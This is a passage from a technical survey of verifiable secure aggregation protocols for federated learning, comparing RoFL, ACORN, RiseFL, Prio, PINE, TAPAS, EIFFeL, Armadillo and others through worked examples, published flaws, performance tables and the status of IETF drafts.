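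The ACORN paper also reports training the four models used in the RoFL experiments. ACORN-detect increased uploads by at most 5 per cent, which removes the bandwidth problem, but it increased computing time much more. With an L∞ bound, a client's computing time per round rose from 21 to 97 seconds for the large image classifier and from 0.9 to 18 seconds for the small one.

### RiseFL estimates the length

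RiseFL reduces computation by testing the length of an update statistically. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases this test on a property of the normal distribution. If every entry of a vector a is drawn from the standard normal distribution, the inner product of a with an update u is also normally distributed, and its standard deviation is the length of u. The average of many such inner products, each squared, therefore approximates the squared length of u.

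The client first commits to its update. The server then draws k random vectors, and the client proves that

⟨a₁, u⟩² + ⟨a₂, u⟩² + … + ⟨aₖ, u⟩² ≤ γ · B²

where ⟨a, u⟩ is the inner product and B is the L2 bound. The factor γ is large enough that a client within the bound fails with probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

The client commits to each coordinate uⱼ as g^uⱼ · wⱼ^r, with a different public wⱼ for each coordinate and the same secret r for all of them. The server can check a commitment to each inner product of u with a random vector by multiplying powers of these commitments. The client then needs range proofs and proofs of squaring only for the k inner products. In the timing experiments, k is 1,000 whether the model has ten thousand parameters or a million. The client still has to commit to every coordinate and check the group elements that the server prepares from the random vectors, so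 its work grows with the model, but slowly.

RiseFL gives up the sharp limit in exchange for the shorter proof. For 1,000 vectors, γ is about 1,700, while an update of length exactly B typically produces a sum of around 1,000 · B². By Zhu and colleagues' formula, an attacker's update that is 20 per cent over the bound almost always passes, one 30 per cent over passes slightly more than half the time, and one 50 per cent over passes less than once in 500 million attempts. The extra length available to an attacker seems small, and the server can lower B to compensate, although it then clips honest clients' updates harder.

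The check detects an enormous value in a single coordinate, which RoFL's spot checks could miss. Every coordinate enters every inner product, so such a value inflates nearly all of the products.

Zhu and colleagues measured how long a client's work took when there were 100 clients, up to 10 of them malicious. EIFFeL, in which the clients check one another's updates, was by far the slowest.

| Parameters | RiseFL | ACORN | RoFL | EIFFeL |
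|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 s | 2.6 s | 4.5 s | 16 s |
| 10,000 | 2.3 s | 25 s | 47 s | 161 s |
| 100,000 | 9.3 s | 261 s | 502 s | 1,536 s |

The reported speed-ups of 28, 53 and 164 times come from the last row. The 28-fold figure probably overstates RiseFL's advantage. Bell and colleagues measured 36 seconds for ACORN-detect with 131,000 coordinates, about a seventh of the time that Zhu and colleagues report for a smaller update. RiseFL is about four times as fast as ACORN-detect in Bell and colleagues' measurement, and some of the remaining difference may come from differences between the two teams' laptops.

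RiseFL also uploads more, because it returns to one commitment per coordinate. At 100,000 parameters, each RiseFL client sends 3.5 megabytes, compared with 0.3 for ACORN. The better choice depends on whether the clients are short of bandwidth or processing power. RiseFL might well suit hospitals on fast connections, while ACORN-detect might well suit phones on mobile data.

Another advantage of RiseFL over ACORN-detect is that the server can leave out clients that fail the check and still unmask the sum of the rest, as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. This works because each client splits its r among the others by secret sharing.

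### Flaws in published protocols

Ma and colleagues found that ACORN-detect, as published, can fail even when everyone is honest. When the masked updates arrive, the server decides which clients' updates to count, but it receives the clients' answers for the joint mask proof one step later. If a client disconnects in between, the product includes its mask commitment but its answer is missing, so the check fails and the server abandons the round. If each of 500 clients had a 1 per cent chance of dropping out at that point, fewer than one round in a hundred would finish.

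The flaw exposes no data and lets no bad update through, but it undermines dropout tolerance, one of the protocol's main purposes. The repaired version collects the answers in an additional communication round and counts only the clients that have sent both a masked update and an answer. Ma and colleagues used this version when they compared ACORN-detect with their own system, Armadillo. They also think the gap they found in RoFL's privacy argument against a malicious server extends to ACORN-detect, although Bell and colleagues say they have a formal proof.

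LZKSA (Zhi Lu and Songfeng Lu, 2025) is a norm proof based on lattices, the regular grids of points behind most cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Its problem is much worse, because *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) shows that a client can satisfy the proof with an invalid input.

Suppose the bound is 10. The client hides its value x with a mask μ, and for a challenge of 11 it returns z = μ + 11x. The server accepts if z is at most 12 · 10 = 120. If x is 11 and the mask is 0 or more, z is at least 121 and the server rejects it. But the client chooses the mask, and the proof doesn't force it to be positive or small. With x = 11 and μ = −1, z is 120 and the server accepts. With x = 1,000 and μ = −11,000, z is 0, which the server also accepts.

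Committing to the mask beforehand would not help, because LZKSA's commitments don't bind the client. The protocol never checks the size of the random noise in them, so a client can open a commitment to any value by computing the noise that fits.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also found a privacy failure in LZKSA. It has nothing like the projection test's restarts, so the hidden value shifts the distribution of the answers, and a server could recover that value by averaging them. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou were promoting a competing system, but anyone can check the arithmetic of the counterexample by hand.

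### What the secrecy rests on

A proof only has to be sound when the server checks it. Someone who learns to forge Bulletproofs in 2035 can't poison a model trained in 2026. The updates have to stay secret for much longer, because an attacker can store masked updates now and unmask them if the cryptography behind the masks is later broken.

In ACORN-detect, the masks are more vulnerable to a future quantum computer than the update and mask commitments, since a Pedersen commitment on its own fits every possible vector. Clients expand the masks from seeds with the cipher AES. If they agree on the seeds by Diffie–Hellman, an attacker with a quantum computer could recover the masks from recorded traffic, as in ordinary secure aggregation. RiseFL has an additional weakness because each client publishes g^r. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can find r and read the whole update from its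 commitments.

Bell and colleagues also designed a version of ACORN with masks based on ring learning with errors (ring-LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from equations with small random errors. The equations have an algebraic structure that makes them compact. These lattice-based masks are faster to compute, but the proofs take longer, 26 seconds instead of 19 for 65,536 coordinates. They would not protect recorded traffic unless the clients also replaced Diffie–Hellman, because the seeds would otherwise be as exposed as before.

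The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes the structure in ring-LWE. It points out that the best-known argument for ring-LWE's security assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard, and argues that no expert would rely on that assumption today. This weakens a reason to trust ring-LWE but does not break it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks, found with AI, on the signature scheme HAWK and on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither result affects systems in use, so the full AES that expands ACORN's masks remains unbroken.

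In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its initial assessment that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers, but it expects the attack to improve. ACORN's ring-LWE masks use different parameters from those standards, so the assessment does not establish whether they are secure. Anyone deploying the ring-LWE version should have its parameters rechecked. The attack would need a quantum computer, and it does not affect the ordinary version of ACORN-detect, RoFL or RiseFL, because none of them uses lattices.

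The announcement of 5 December 2026 could matter more for those three. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, but they named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether Diffie–Hellman is affected. Nobody has reported a break of any secure aggregation protocol.

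In either case, the sensible precaution is to agree on the seeds with ML-KEM. This takes some redesign, because one client in each pair must send the other an encrypted message, whereas Diffie–Hellman needs only the two public keys. In ACORN-detect, the proofs don't need to be replaced until someone is close to being able to forge them. RoFL and RiseFL would also need new commitments.

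## How two non-colluding servers check an update in Prio and PINE

RoFL, ACORN and RiseFL need commitments because a single server receives everything a client sends. If the client divides its update between two servers run by different organisations, neither server can reconstruct it alone, but they can check it together using little more than addition and multiplication. Clients have to trust the two organisations not to pool what they receive.

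### Splitting an update in two

To split a value into two shares, a client picks a random number as the first share and subtracts that from the value to get the second. The three clients from the first example would share their values of 2, 3 and 100 this way, using arithmetic modulo 1000.

| Client | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 614 | 388 |
| B | 3 | 95 | 908 |
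| C | 100 | 731 | 369 |
| Total | 105 | 440 | 665 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals add up to 1105, which is 105 modulo 1000. Server 1 learns nothing from A's 614, because A was equally likely to pick that number whatever A's value was. Server 2 likewise learns nothing from 388 alone. Anyone who has both numbers can add them modulo 1000 to get A's value, 2.

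In a real update, the client shares every coordinate this way. It can send one server a short seed that expands into the random share, so only the other server needs to receive a full-length vector.

Clients do less work than under single-server protocols. They don't agree on masks with one another, and they can disconnect after one upload without anything needing repair. If an update fails a check, both servers leave out its shares and continue. By comparison, the repaired version of ACORN-detect takes seven rounds of communication by Ma and colleagues' count. But C's 100 is still in the total, and neither of its shares, 731 and 369, looks different from an honest client's.

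### Prio's proof on shared data

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) introduced the secret-shared non-interactive proof (SNIP), which servers can check while holding only shares. The system is meant for usage statistics, such as how many phones have a certain app, and works with two or more servers.

The servers write the validity check as a series of additions and multiplications. They can add shared numbers without communicating, as in the table, but multiplying is harder. If server 1 holds u₁ and v₁ and server 2 holds u₂ and v₂, the product (u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂) contains u₁ · v₂, which neither server can compute alone. In a SNIP, the client does the multiplications and the servers test all of them at once.

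Suppose a client must show that its number x is 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 101. The condition is x · (x − 1) = 0, which takes one multiplication. For x = 1, the proof goes as follows:

1. The client picks two random numbers, say 4 and 7. It draws a line f with f(0) = 4 and f(1) = x, and a line g with g(0) = 7 and g(1) = x − 1. This gives f(t) = 4 − 3t and g(t) = 7 − 7t.
2. It multiplies them to get h(t) = 28 − 49t + 21t², and sends each server shares of 4, of 7 and of the coefficients of h.
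3. Each server works out its shares of f and g from its shares of x, 4 and 7.
4. One server picks a random r, and the servers check that f(r) · g(r) = h(r). For r = 10, both sides are 1638, or 22 modulo 101.
5. The value h(1) should be the product x · (x − 1), so the servers publish their shares of it and check that they add up to 0.

A client with x = 3 has f(t) = 4 − t and g(t) = 7 − 5t. If it sends the true product f · g as h, then h(1) = 6 and it fails step 5. It could instead send h(t) = 28 − 33t + 5t², which makes h(1) = 0. But then f · g − h = 6t, which is 60 at r = 10, so the client fails step 4.

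With M multiplications, f and g pass through M + 1 points each and h has degree 2M. The servers actually test whether t · (f(t) · g(t) − h(t)) is 0 at t = r. If the client has cheated, this is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2M + 1, so it is 0 for at most that many values of r. The chance that a cheating client passes is therefore at most

(2M + 1) / |F|

where |F| is the number of values r can take. In the example this is 3/101. For 16 million multiplications and 64-bit numbers, it is less than one in 500 billion, and the servers can lower it by repeating the test or using larger numbers. The bound holds however much computing power the client has, whereas a client that could compute discrete logarithms could forge RoFL's proofs.

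Step 4 still requires the servers to multiply two shared numbers, u = f(r) and v = r · g(r). For this the client also sends shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, a technique due to Donald Beaver. The servers publish u − a and v − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random, and use the identity

u · v = (u − a)(v − b) + (u − a) · b + (v − b) · a + c

Every term on the right is public, shared, or a public number times a shared one, so each server can compute its share of u · v without the other's help. A cheating client might send a wrong c to try to cancel the error in its proof, which shifts the tested polynomial by a constant. The extra factor t leaves the polynomial with no constant term of its own, so the shift can't cancel it, and the client has to fix c before it knows r.

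The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per submission, however long the client's vector is. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's test with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower.

Updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest, even if the others actively deviate from the protocol. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou list Prio as private only against semi-honest servers, which contradicts the proof in the Prio paper. An outsider who records both uploads and later breaks their encryption would have both shares, so the connections need post-quantum key exchange, as ACORN's seeds do.

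The total is only guaranteed to be correct if every server is honest. A malicious server can add 500 to its published total, or add a backdoored update, and Prio has no way to detect it. Adding a second server therefore protects clients' privacy from the first, but the model's owner must trust one more server not to poison the model. A malicious server can also make honest clients' proofs fail, which excludes their updates from the total. If it excluded all but one client, the total would reveal that client's update, so the honest server should refuse to publish totals over small groups.

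Prio's servers can check any public condition on a single update, but they ultimately compute a sum. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh show that this rules out a compact encoding for computing exact medians. If n clients each hold a number between 1 and n, any encoding whose sum reveals the exact median must be at least about n / log n long.

### Why sharing every bit is expensive

A Prio client proves that a number lies in a range by using the number's binary digits. Bulletproofs also use the digits and compress them into a short proof, but a Prio client sends a share of every digit, and each share is as large as a share of the whole number.

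Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2024), in *PINE*, calculated how much communication this adds for model updates. They assume coordinates with 15 binary digits of precision and 64-bit shares. The shares must be that long so that the servers can add up many updates and square the coordinates without wraparound. Sending 16 shares per coordinate instead of one increases the upload for a million coordinates from 8 megabytes to 128. Rothblum and colleagues put the extra communication at over 1,500 per cent. Later work shortened the proof that the digits are 0 or 1 to roughly the square root of its former length, but this helps little when the digits make up nearly all of the upload.

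### PINE's test for wraparound

PINE, developed mostly at Apple, proves an exact bound on an update's Euclidean length without sharing the digits of its coordinates. The servers first check that the squared length, computed modulo q, is at most B². The squared length is a single number, so sharing its digits adds little overhead. If the check passes, the true squared length is either at most B² or, because of wraparound, at least q. The servers must still rule out the second case, which RoFL does with a range proof for each coordinate.

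To tell these apart, the servers draw a random vector z of 0s, 1s and −1s, about half of them 0s, as in ACORN-detect's rough test. The client must prove that the dot product of z and its update lies between −αB and αB, where α = √ln(2/η) and η is the largest acceptable chance that an honest client fails one test. The servers know z, so they can compute shares of the dot product, and the client sends shares of digits only for the result.

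Suppose q is 101, B is 3 and α is 2, so the limits are −6 and 6. The honest update (2, 2) always passes, because its dot product with any z is between −4 and 4. The update (10, 1) has a squared length of 101, which is 0 modulo 101. It fails half the time, because the first entry of z is nonzero half the time and the dot product then has an absolute value of at least 9.

Rothblum and colleagues prove that any update that wraps around fails with probability at least 1/2 if q is at least 81α²B². If some coordinate is larger than 2αB, this follows by the same argument as for ACORN-detect. Otherwise, the update must have many moderately large coordinates, so its dot product roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at least √(q/2). For 64-bit shares and a B of 2¹⁵, that is more than 90,000 times B, so the dot product seldom falls within the limits.

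Honest clients also fail a test now and then, and the servers could learn something about the update from a failure. To hide failures, a PINE client shares one more bit for each test, which is 1 if the test counts and 0 if the servers should ignore it. The servers multiply the test's equation by this bit, so an ignored test passes automatically, and they check that exactly three quarters of the bits are 1. An honest client almost always passes enough tests, and it switches off some successful ones to reach the exact number. A cheating client must pass three quarters of the tests with at most an even chance on each. With r tests, it succeeds with probability at most e^(−r/8), which is about 2⁻⁵⁰ for 280 tests, though an exact calculation shows that fewer tests are enough.

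The number of tests doesn't depend on the length of the update, and the proof that the squares add up correctly grows only with the square root of that length. The overhead in the table below is the communication beyond the shares, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁵⁰.

| Coordinates | Shares alone | Sharing every bit | PINE | PINE, differentially private variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 KB | over 1,500% | 22% | 4.77% |
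| 100,000 | 800 KB | over 1,500% | 3.18% | 1.46% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 MB | over 1,500% | 0.49% | 0.32% |
| 10,000,000 | 80 MB | over 1,500% | 0.13% | 12.63% |

In absolute terms, PINE's proof grows from about 18 kilobytes to about 100 as the update becomes a thousand times longer. The percentages make PINE's overhead look slightly smaller, because they compare the proof with 64-bit shares, which are already several times as long as the coordinates they hide. For 262,144 coordinates, the shares alone take 2.1 megabytes, about twice ACORN-detect's whole upload, although they can hold totals over millions of clients instead of a thousand.

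The last column describes a simpler scheme that lets each server learn a little about the update. The client draws a vector R of random noise and splits its update u into the shares −R and u + R. Both shares are short enough for the servers to check their lengths directly. Two short vectors can't add up to one long enough to wrap around, so the client can skip the dot products. One server holds a noisy copy of the update, but the noise is much larger than the update and provides differential privacy with ε = 0.1. This means that switching to any other permitted update changes the probability of what a server receives by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from a tiny chance of failure.

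Rothblum and colleagues consider this reasonable because the published total often has no stronger protection than differential privacy. But the leaks add up if the same client takes part in many rounds. At ten million coordinates, the noise no longer fits into 8-byte shares, so the shares grow to 9 bytes, which accounts for the jump to 12.63 per cent.

### Who does the work in Prio+, ELSA and TAPAS

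*Prio+* (Jaffe, 2023) avoids large shares by having the client split each binary digit of its number into two one-bit shares, one for each server. To share 5, or 101 in binary, a client could send 110 to one server and 011 to the other. Where the two strings differ, the digit is 1. Any two three-digit strings combine into a number from 0 to 7, so the client doesn't need to prove that its number is in that range. For a survey of true/false answers, clients encoded their data more than 350 times faster than in Prio and sent messages nearly five times smaller.

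This creates more work for the servers, which can't add numbers in this form and must first convert them into ordinary shares. The conversion uses random values that the servers have prepared together by oblivious transfer, a fairly resource-intensive protocol in which one party obtains one of two messages without revealing which. Rothblum and colleagues point out that, for each client, the servers exchange more data than PINE's shares would take up. Prio+ also limits only the individual coordinates, so bounding the Euclidean length requires another protocol.

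ELSA, a two-server system built for federated learning, has the clients supply the random values. The servers then don't need the oblivious transfers, but each client has to send more than one extra full-size number per coordinate. Clients can upload these values before they know their updates, which might suit hospitals that take part in every round but doesn't suit anonymous phones that connect once. ELSA keeps updates private from a malicious server, but Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou note that when a check fails, the honest server can't tell whether the client or the other server is to blame.

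Their own system, TAPAS, gives the two servers different jobs. Server 1 receives the masked updates, and server 2 receives only the short seeds from which the clients made their masks. A client with update x, seed s and small random errors e sends server 1

y = A · s + e + Δ · x

where A is a public matrix that stretches the seed to the length of the update, and Δ is a scaling factor that lifts x above the errors.

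For an example with single numbers, let A be 37 and Δ be 100, and work modulo 1000. A client with x = 2, s = 5 and e = 1 sends 386. Another client, with x = 3, s = 9 and e = −2, sends 631. Server 1 adds these and gets 17. Server 2 adds the seeds and reports 14, so server 1 subtracts 37 · 14 = 518, which leaves 499 modulo 1000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 5, the correct total.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou found TAPAS to be 93 times faster than Prio and 17.5 times faster than ELSA for updates with 262,144 coordinates. The second server can run on a laptop, which should make it easier to find somebody willing to run it. Clients prove their norm bounds to server 1 with either Bulletproofs or a lattice-based proof. The lattice version should resist quantum computers, but its bounds are looser. Unlike Prio and ELSA, TAPAS can also identify a server that cheats. However, according to a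 table in the paper, the second server's computation grows with the length of the update in the Bulletproofs version with this feature, so TAPAS loses some of its advantage.

In TAPAS, server 1 holds a complete encrypted update, whereas each server in Prio holds one of two random-looking shares. Keeping the update private from server 1 therefore depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem. TAPAS uses plain LWE, which lacks the algebraic structure that has drawn criticism in ring-LWE.

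### Several aggregators and small masks in Aion

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among a group of servers called aggregators. At the start of training, each client splits one secret key among them. In every round, the client derives a fresh mask from its key. The sum of the clients' masks equals, up to small errors, the mask derived from the sum of their keys. The aggregators can therefore add their shares and reconstruct only the total mask, never an individual client's. They also check one another's shares against commitments.

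With 4,096 clients and 8 aggregators, Aion ran 563.64 times faster than Flamingo, an earlier single-server system, and sent 97.98 per cent less data. Flamingo doesn't validate updates, so this comparison mostly reflects Aion's more efficient masking.

Aion checks an update's validity without a zero-knowledge proof. Clients keep their masks below a set percentage of the model's size, and the aggregators measure the Euclidean length of the masked update directly. The aggregators tighten the permitted range as training goes on. Liu and colleagues report that Aion completely resisted the attacks they tried, even when half the clients were poisoned.

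However, the check seems to undermine the mask. In ordinary secure aggregation, a mask hides a number because the mask can take any value in the full range. If an aggregator sees 10.4 and knows that the mask is between −1 and 1, the client's number must lie between 9.4 and 11.4. If the mask is small enough for the aggregators to judge the update's length, they can also estimate the update itself. Liu and colleagues' speed figures are a good argument for the single mask, but anyone who needs the earlier protocols' privacy would need to pair it with a different validity check.

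### Standards and deployments

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and its research arm are working on two documents based on Prio. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including an updated Prio called Prio3. Christopher Patton, one of its editors, told the IETF's *CFRG* (2023), the group responsible for the document, that it was ready for last call, the final round of comments. Revision 22, dated 14 August 2026, was still a draft, but its latest changes respond to the shepherd, who steers the document towards publication. The group intends to publish it as an informational document, not a formal standard.

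The companion document, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Pitman, Patton and colleagues, 2026), covers the messages between clients and servers. It reached a working-group last call in September 2025, but in December the group held it back because it needed revisions and depends on the unfinished cryptography document. In spring 2026 the editors told the IETF mailing list that they hoped to resume the last call, and they published revision 18 in May.

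Neither document gives model updates the protection that PINE offers. Prio3 can add up vectors of bounded integers, but it still shares every digit of each integer. Revision 18 of the cryptography document halved the number of shares for some ranges, to one per digit. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2025) proposed a specification of PINE for federated learning, but the draft expired in August 2025 without the IETF's endorsement.

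Jaffe reported in 2023 that Mozilla had built its own version of Prio to collect browser statistics, and that Apple and Google were using Prio for analytics in their Covid-19 exposure notification system. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit organisation, was running Prio as a service for others. All of these deployments collect statistics rather than train models.

### Can anyone find a second server?

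Ma and colleagues think two-server designs don't fit federated learning as companies practise it. A company could run both servers itself and keep them isolated from each other, but Ma and colleagues say this is rarely realistic. It could instead set up servers elsewhere, but this adds engineering work and operational risk. They observe that industry has consistently used a single server.

The Prio deployments show that independent operators exist, at least for statistics. ISRG offers the service that Ma and colleagues consider hard to arrange. But a browser statistic may be a few numbers, while a Prio server must process eight gigabytes of shares in every round for a thousand clients with a million coordinates each. An outside organisation might reasonably agree to handle the statistics but refuse the larger workload. TAPAS addresses this part of Ma and colleagues' objection. Two of its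 authors, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, had also worked with Ma on Armadillo, which argues for a single server.

Two servers that pool their shares can read every update, and clients can't detect it. Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce this risk. An honest operator can limit the damage by deleting its shares after each round, so that a later change of ownership or a court order doesn't expose past updates.

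Single-server protocols also rely on assumptions that clients can't verify. Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol and colludes with only a limited share of the clients. A company that controls both the server and the registry of client keys could create enough fake clients to isolate one person's update. For a phone owner, a second server run by a named non-profit with a reputation to lose is probably a better safeguard than the assumption that most of the other phones are real. Hospitals or banks that train a model together may not need an outsider, since two competing members could run the servers.

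## How EIFFeL, ACORN-robust and Armadillo remove invalid updates without stopping the round

In a two-server system, the servers leave out the shares of any update that fails its check and continue the round. Some single-server systems can't do this. ACORN-detect abandons the round if any check fails, and RoFL has to abandon it if the masks don't cancel. An attacker who can't get a poisoned update past the check can therefore still stop the training.

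A small share of malicious clients can make most rounds fail. Suppose each round uses 500 clients picked at random, and every malicious client spoils the rounds it joins. About 39 per cent of rounds fail if one client in a thousand is malicious, and only about one round in 150 succeeds if one in a hundred is. Trying again with other clients doesn't improve these odds. The server can't identify a client that spoils a round with a false mask, so it can't exclude that client from the next one.

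### What removal has to guarantee

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call their goal secure aggregation with verified inputs. The total must contain only valid updates, and it must include every honest client's, so the server can't meet the first condition by discarding clients freely. Nobody may learn anything about an honest client's update except that it is valid and what the sum of the honest updates reveals. The definition allows this sum to be revealed because attackers can always subtract their own contributions from the total. If C sent 9 and the total is 14, C knows that A and B sent 5 between them.

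Ma and colleagues use Prio's term disruption resistance, which means that malicious clients can affect the total only by choosing their own updates from the permitted range. Both definitions still allow poisoning within that range, so if the limit is 10, an attacker can send 10.

### EIFFeL makes the clients check one another

EIFFeL, presented in 2022, uses Prio's proofs on shared data but has only one server, so the other clients take the place of Prio's additional servers. Some of these clients may be malicious, and with Prio's way of splitting numbers, a single wrong share changes the result. EIFFeL therefore uses Shamir's secret sharing, where a few shares are enough to recover the secret and the rest can expose errors.

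For example, the line 5 + 3x hides the secret 5, and five clients hold the shares 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. The third client is malicious and reports 50 instead of 14, and the fifth doesn't answer. Three of the server's four points lie on the line 5 + 3x. No other line passes through more than two of them, so the server can discard the 50 and recover the 5. If the fourth client had also failed to answer, the server would have had only 8, 11 and 50. Each pair of those points fits a different line, so the server couldn't have told which pair was right.

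In general, with n shares, of which any t determine the secret, the server can correct q wrong shares and e missing ones if

2q + e < n − t + 1

In the example, n is 5 and t is 2, so the server can tolerate one wrong share and one missing share (2 + 1 < 4), but not one wrong and two missing. A wrong share counts twice because the server has to find it as well as do without it.

This formula determines how many malicious clients EIFFeL can handle. If m clients are malicious, t must be at least m + 1, or the attackers could pool their shares and read honest updates. In a group of 100, each update has 99 verifiers. If all m attackers send wrong shares, the condition becomes 2m < 99 − m, so EIFFeL can withstand up to 32 attackers. When between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, it can detect invalid updates but not remove them.

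The protocol has four rounds:

1. Clients post their public keys on a bulletin board that everyone can read, and the server posts the validity check.
2. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares. It posts one encrypted share for every other client, along with commitments that recipients can use to test their shares.
3. Clients test the shares, report bad ones and post their shares of each proof's result. The server decodes the results and removes every client whose update failed.
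4. Each remaining client adds up its shares of the valid updates and sends the sum to the server, which decodes the total.

A malicious client could send bad shares to a few honest clients, or falsely claim to have received bad shares. If more than m clients report the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server removes the sender. If m or fewer do, those clients must publish the shares they received, and anyone can check these against the commitments. An honest sender loses no privacy, because it would be reported only by malicious clients, who already know the shares they publish.

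A malicious server might want to remove honest clients until the total covers only a few clients. But the check results are on the board, so a wrongly removed client can show that its update passed, and the other clients then abort.

EIFFeL's commitments may be a weak point. They use Paul Feldman's scheme, which publishes g raised to each coefficient of the sharing curve. One coefficient is the secret itself, so the scheme publishes g^w for each coordinate w. In its standard form, the scheme would expose the updates, because a coordinate rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values and anyone could try them all, which would be impossible if w could be any 76-digit number. RoFL prevents this guessing by multiplying g^w by a random mask, h^r. EIFFeL could do the same, but its clients would also have to share the masks, which would add to its already heavy traffic.

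### Which poisoning checks EIFFeL can run

EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that checks a single update using only additions and multiplications. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four such rules. The server sets the rules' thresholds using a clean public dataset, for which the researchers set aside 10,000 training images in their experiments. Two of the rules also use v, an update that the server computes from this dataset.

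| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Norm bound | Whether the update's Euclidean length is below a limit |
| Norm ball | Whether the update is within a set distance of v |
| Zeno++ | Whether the update, rescaled to the length of v, has a large enough inner product with v |
| Cosine similarity | How closely the update's direction matches the previous round's total |

They used seven attacks. Three simple ones reversed the update's sign, multiplied it by a constant or added random noise. Two more, called min-max and min-sum, push the model as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping the malicious updates about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to each other. The attacker knows every honest update in these two attacks, which makes them harder to defend against than most real attacks. The last two were backdoors that made a model read sevens as ones or label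 green cars as birds. Of the 100 clients, five were malicious in the backdoor tests and ten in the others.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the models were about as accurate as when the server applied the same check to visible updates. Summarising these experiments, Bell and colleagues note that the norm bound recovered more than 20 per cent in accuracy in some cases. The bound also widened the gap between main-task and backdoor-task accuracy from roughly 10 per cent to over 80 per cent.

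For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, EIFFeL's clients used a random projection to compress updates with 273,000 coordinates into 10,000 numbers, because sharing the full updates would have taken too many resources. Accuracy fell by about 7 per cent.

The speed figures also depend on this compression. With 100 clients, an iteration on the MNIST digits took 2.4 seconds, but the clients had reduced a 60,000-parameter update to 1,000 numbers. Each client still transferred 13.3 megabytes. Traffic grows in proportion to the update's length, so the uncompressed update would have required about 800 megabytes per client.

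Bell and colleagues put EIFFeL's traffic at 94 megabytes per client for 100 clients and 10,000 coordinates, when 5 per cent of clients are malicious. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 132 megabytes when 10 per cent are malicious, which they compare to streaming 26 seconds of high-definition video. An unprotected update would take 31 kilobytes. Each client handles shares of every other client's whole update, and the number of accompanying commitments grows with the number of attackers EIFFeL must withstand. If EIFFeL must withstand a fixed fraction of attackers in the group, doubling the group quadruples each client's traffic. For 1,000 clients and 262,144 coordinates, Bell and colleagues extrapolate to 240 gigabytes per client.

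### ACORN-robust compares neighbours' masks

ACORN-robust keeps ACORN's short proofs and masks, so clients don't send whole updates to other clients. The server has to find out whose mask is false, which ACORN-detect's joint proof can't show. The two clients that share a mask therefore each commit to it, using commitments that are identical if the masks are. In the first three-client example, B and C shared the mask 639. If C uses 139 instead, its commitment won't match B's. The server can then identify the cheating client, provided the other one is honest.

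Two attackers who share a mask can defeat this comparison. To make that harder to arrange, Bell and colleagues have clients commit to the randomness behind their masks before they learn who their neighbours are. The clients also share their seeds among their neighbours with Feldman's scheme, which is safe here because the seeds are long random numbers that nobody can guess.

After the server removes a client, that client's masks are still in its neighbours' updates. The server has to ask other clients for the information it needs to cancel those masks, and some of them may also cheat. It removes any that do and repeats the process until the remaining masks cancel. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the group size. Ma and colleagues calculated that, for 1,000 clients, 9 rounds are enough in nine runs out of ten if 1 per cent of clients are malicious, 11 if 5 per cent are, and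 13 if 10 per cent are.

The additional traffic is small when attackers are rare. If up to 5 per cent of 1,000 clients are malicious and another 5 per cent drop out, each client sends 1.35 megabytes for an update of 262,144 coordinates, compared with 1.03 for ACORN-detect. Raising both limits to a third increases this to 14 megabytes. The server's work is a larger burden. If each of 1,000 clients has 40 neighbours, checking the shared seeds takes 1.6 million group operations, or about 40 seconds.

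### Armadillo aggregates the keys separately

Armadillo avoids shared masks, so the server has no leftover masks to cancel when it removes a client. Each client encrypts its update as in TAPAS, with a short secret key and small random errors, so the server needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the total. A key has 256 numbers, however long the update is. Armadillo has a committee of clients add up the keys, which they receive in shares, instead of the second server that TAPAS uses.

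Armadillo hides all of the 256 numbers on one curve, because sharing each one separately would be wasteful. For example, the curve 5 + 5x + 2x² can hide the two secrets 5 and 2, because its value is 5 at x = 0 and 2 at x = −1. The shares are the curve's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 23 and 38. Any three shares determine the curve, but one alone reveals nothing about the secrets if the client chose the curve at random from those that pass through both secrets.

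It takes at least 332 shares to determine a curve that hides 256 numbers, so the committee has to be large. Ma and colleagues use 512 members, drawn from all the clients enrolled in the training. By the error-correction formula, the server can recover the summed key if twice the number of wrong shares plus the number of missing shares is below 181. A group of fewer than 76 colluding members learns nothing about a key. These margins are comfortable when at most 5 per cent of clients are malicious and 5 per cent drop out, but much narrower than EIFFeL's tolerance of almost a third.

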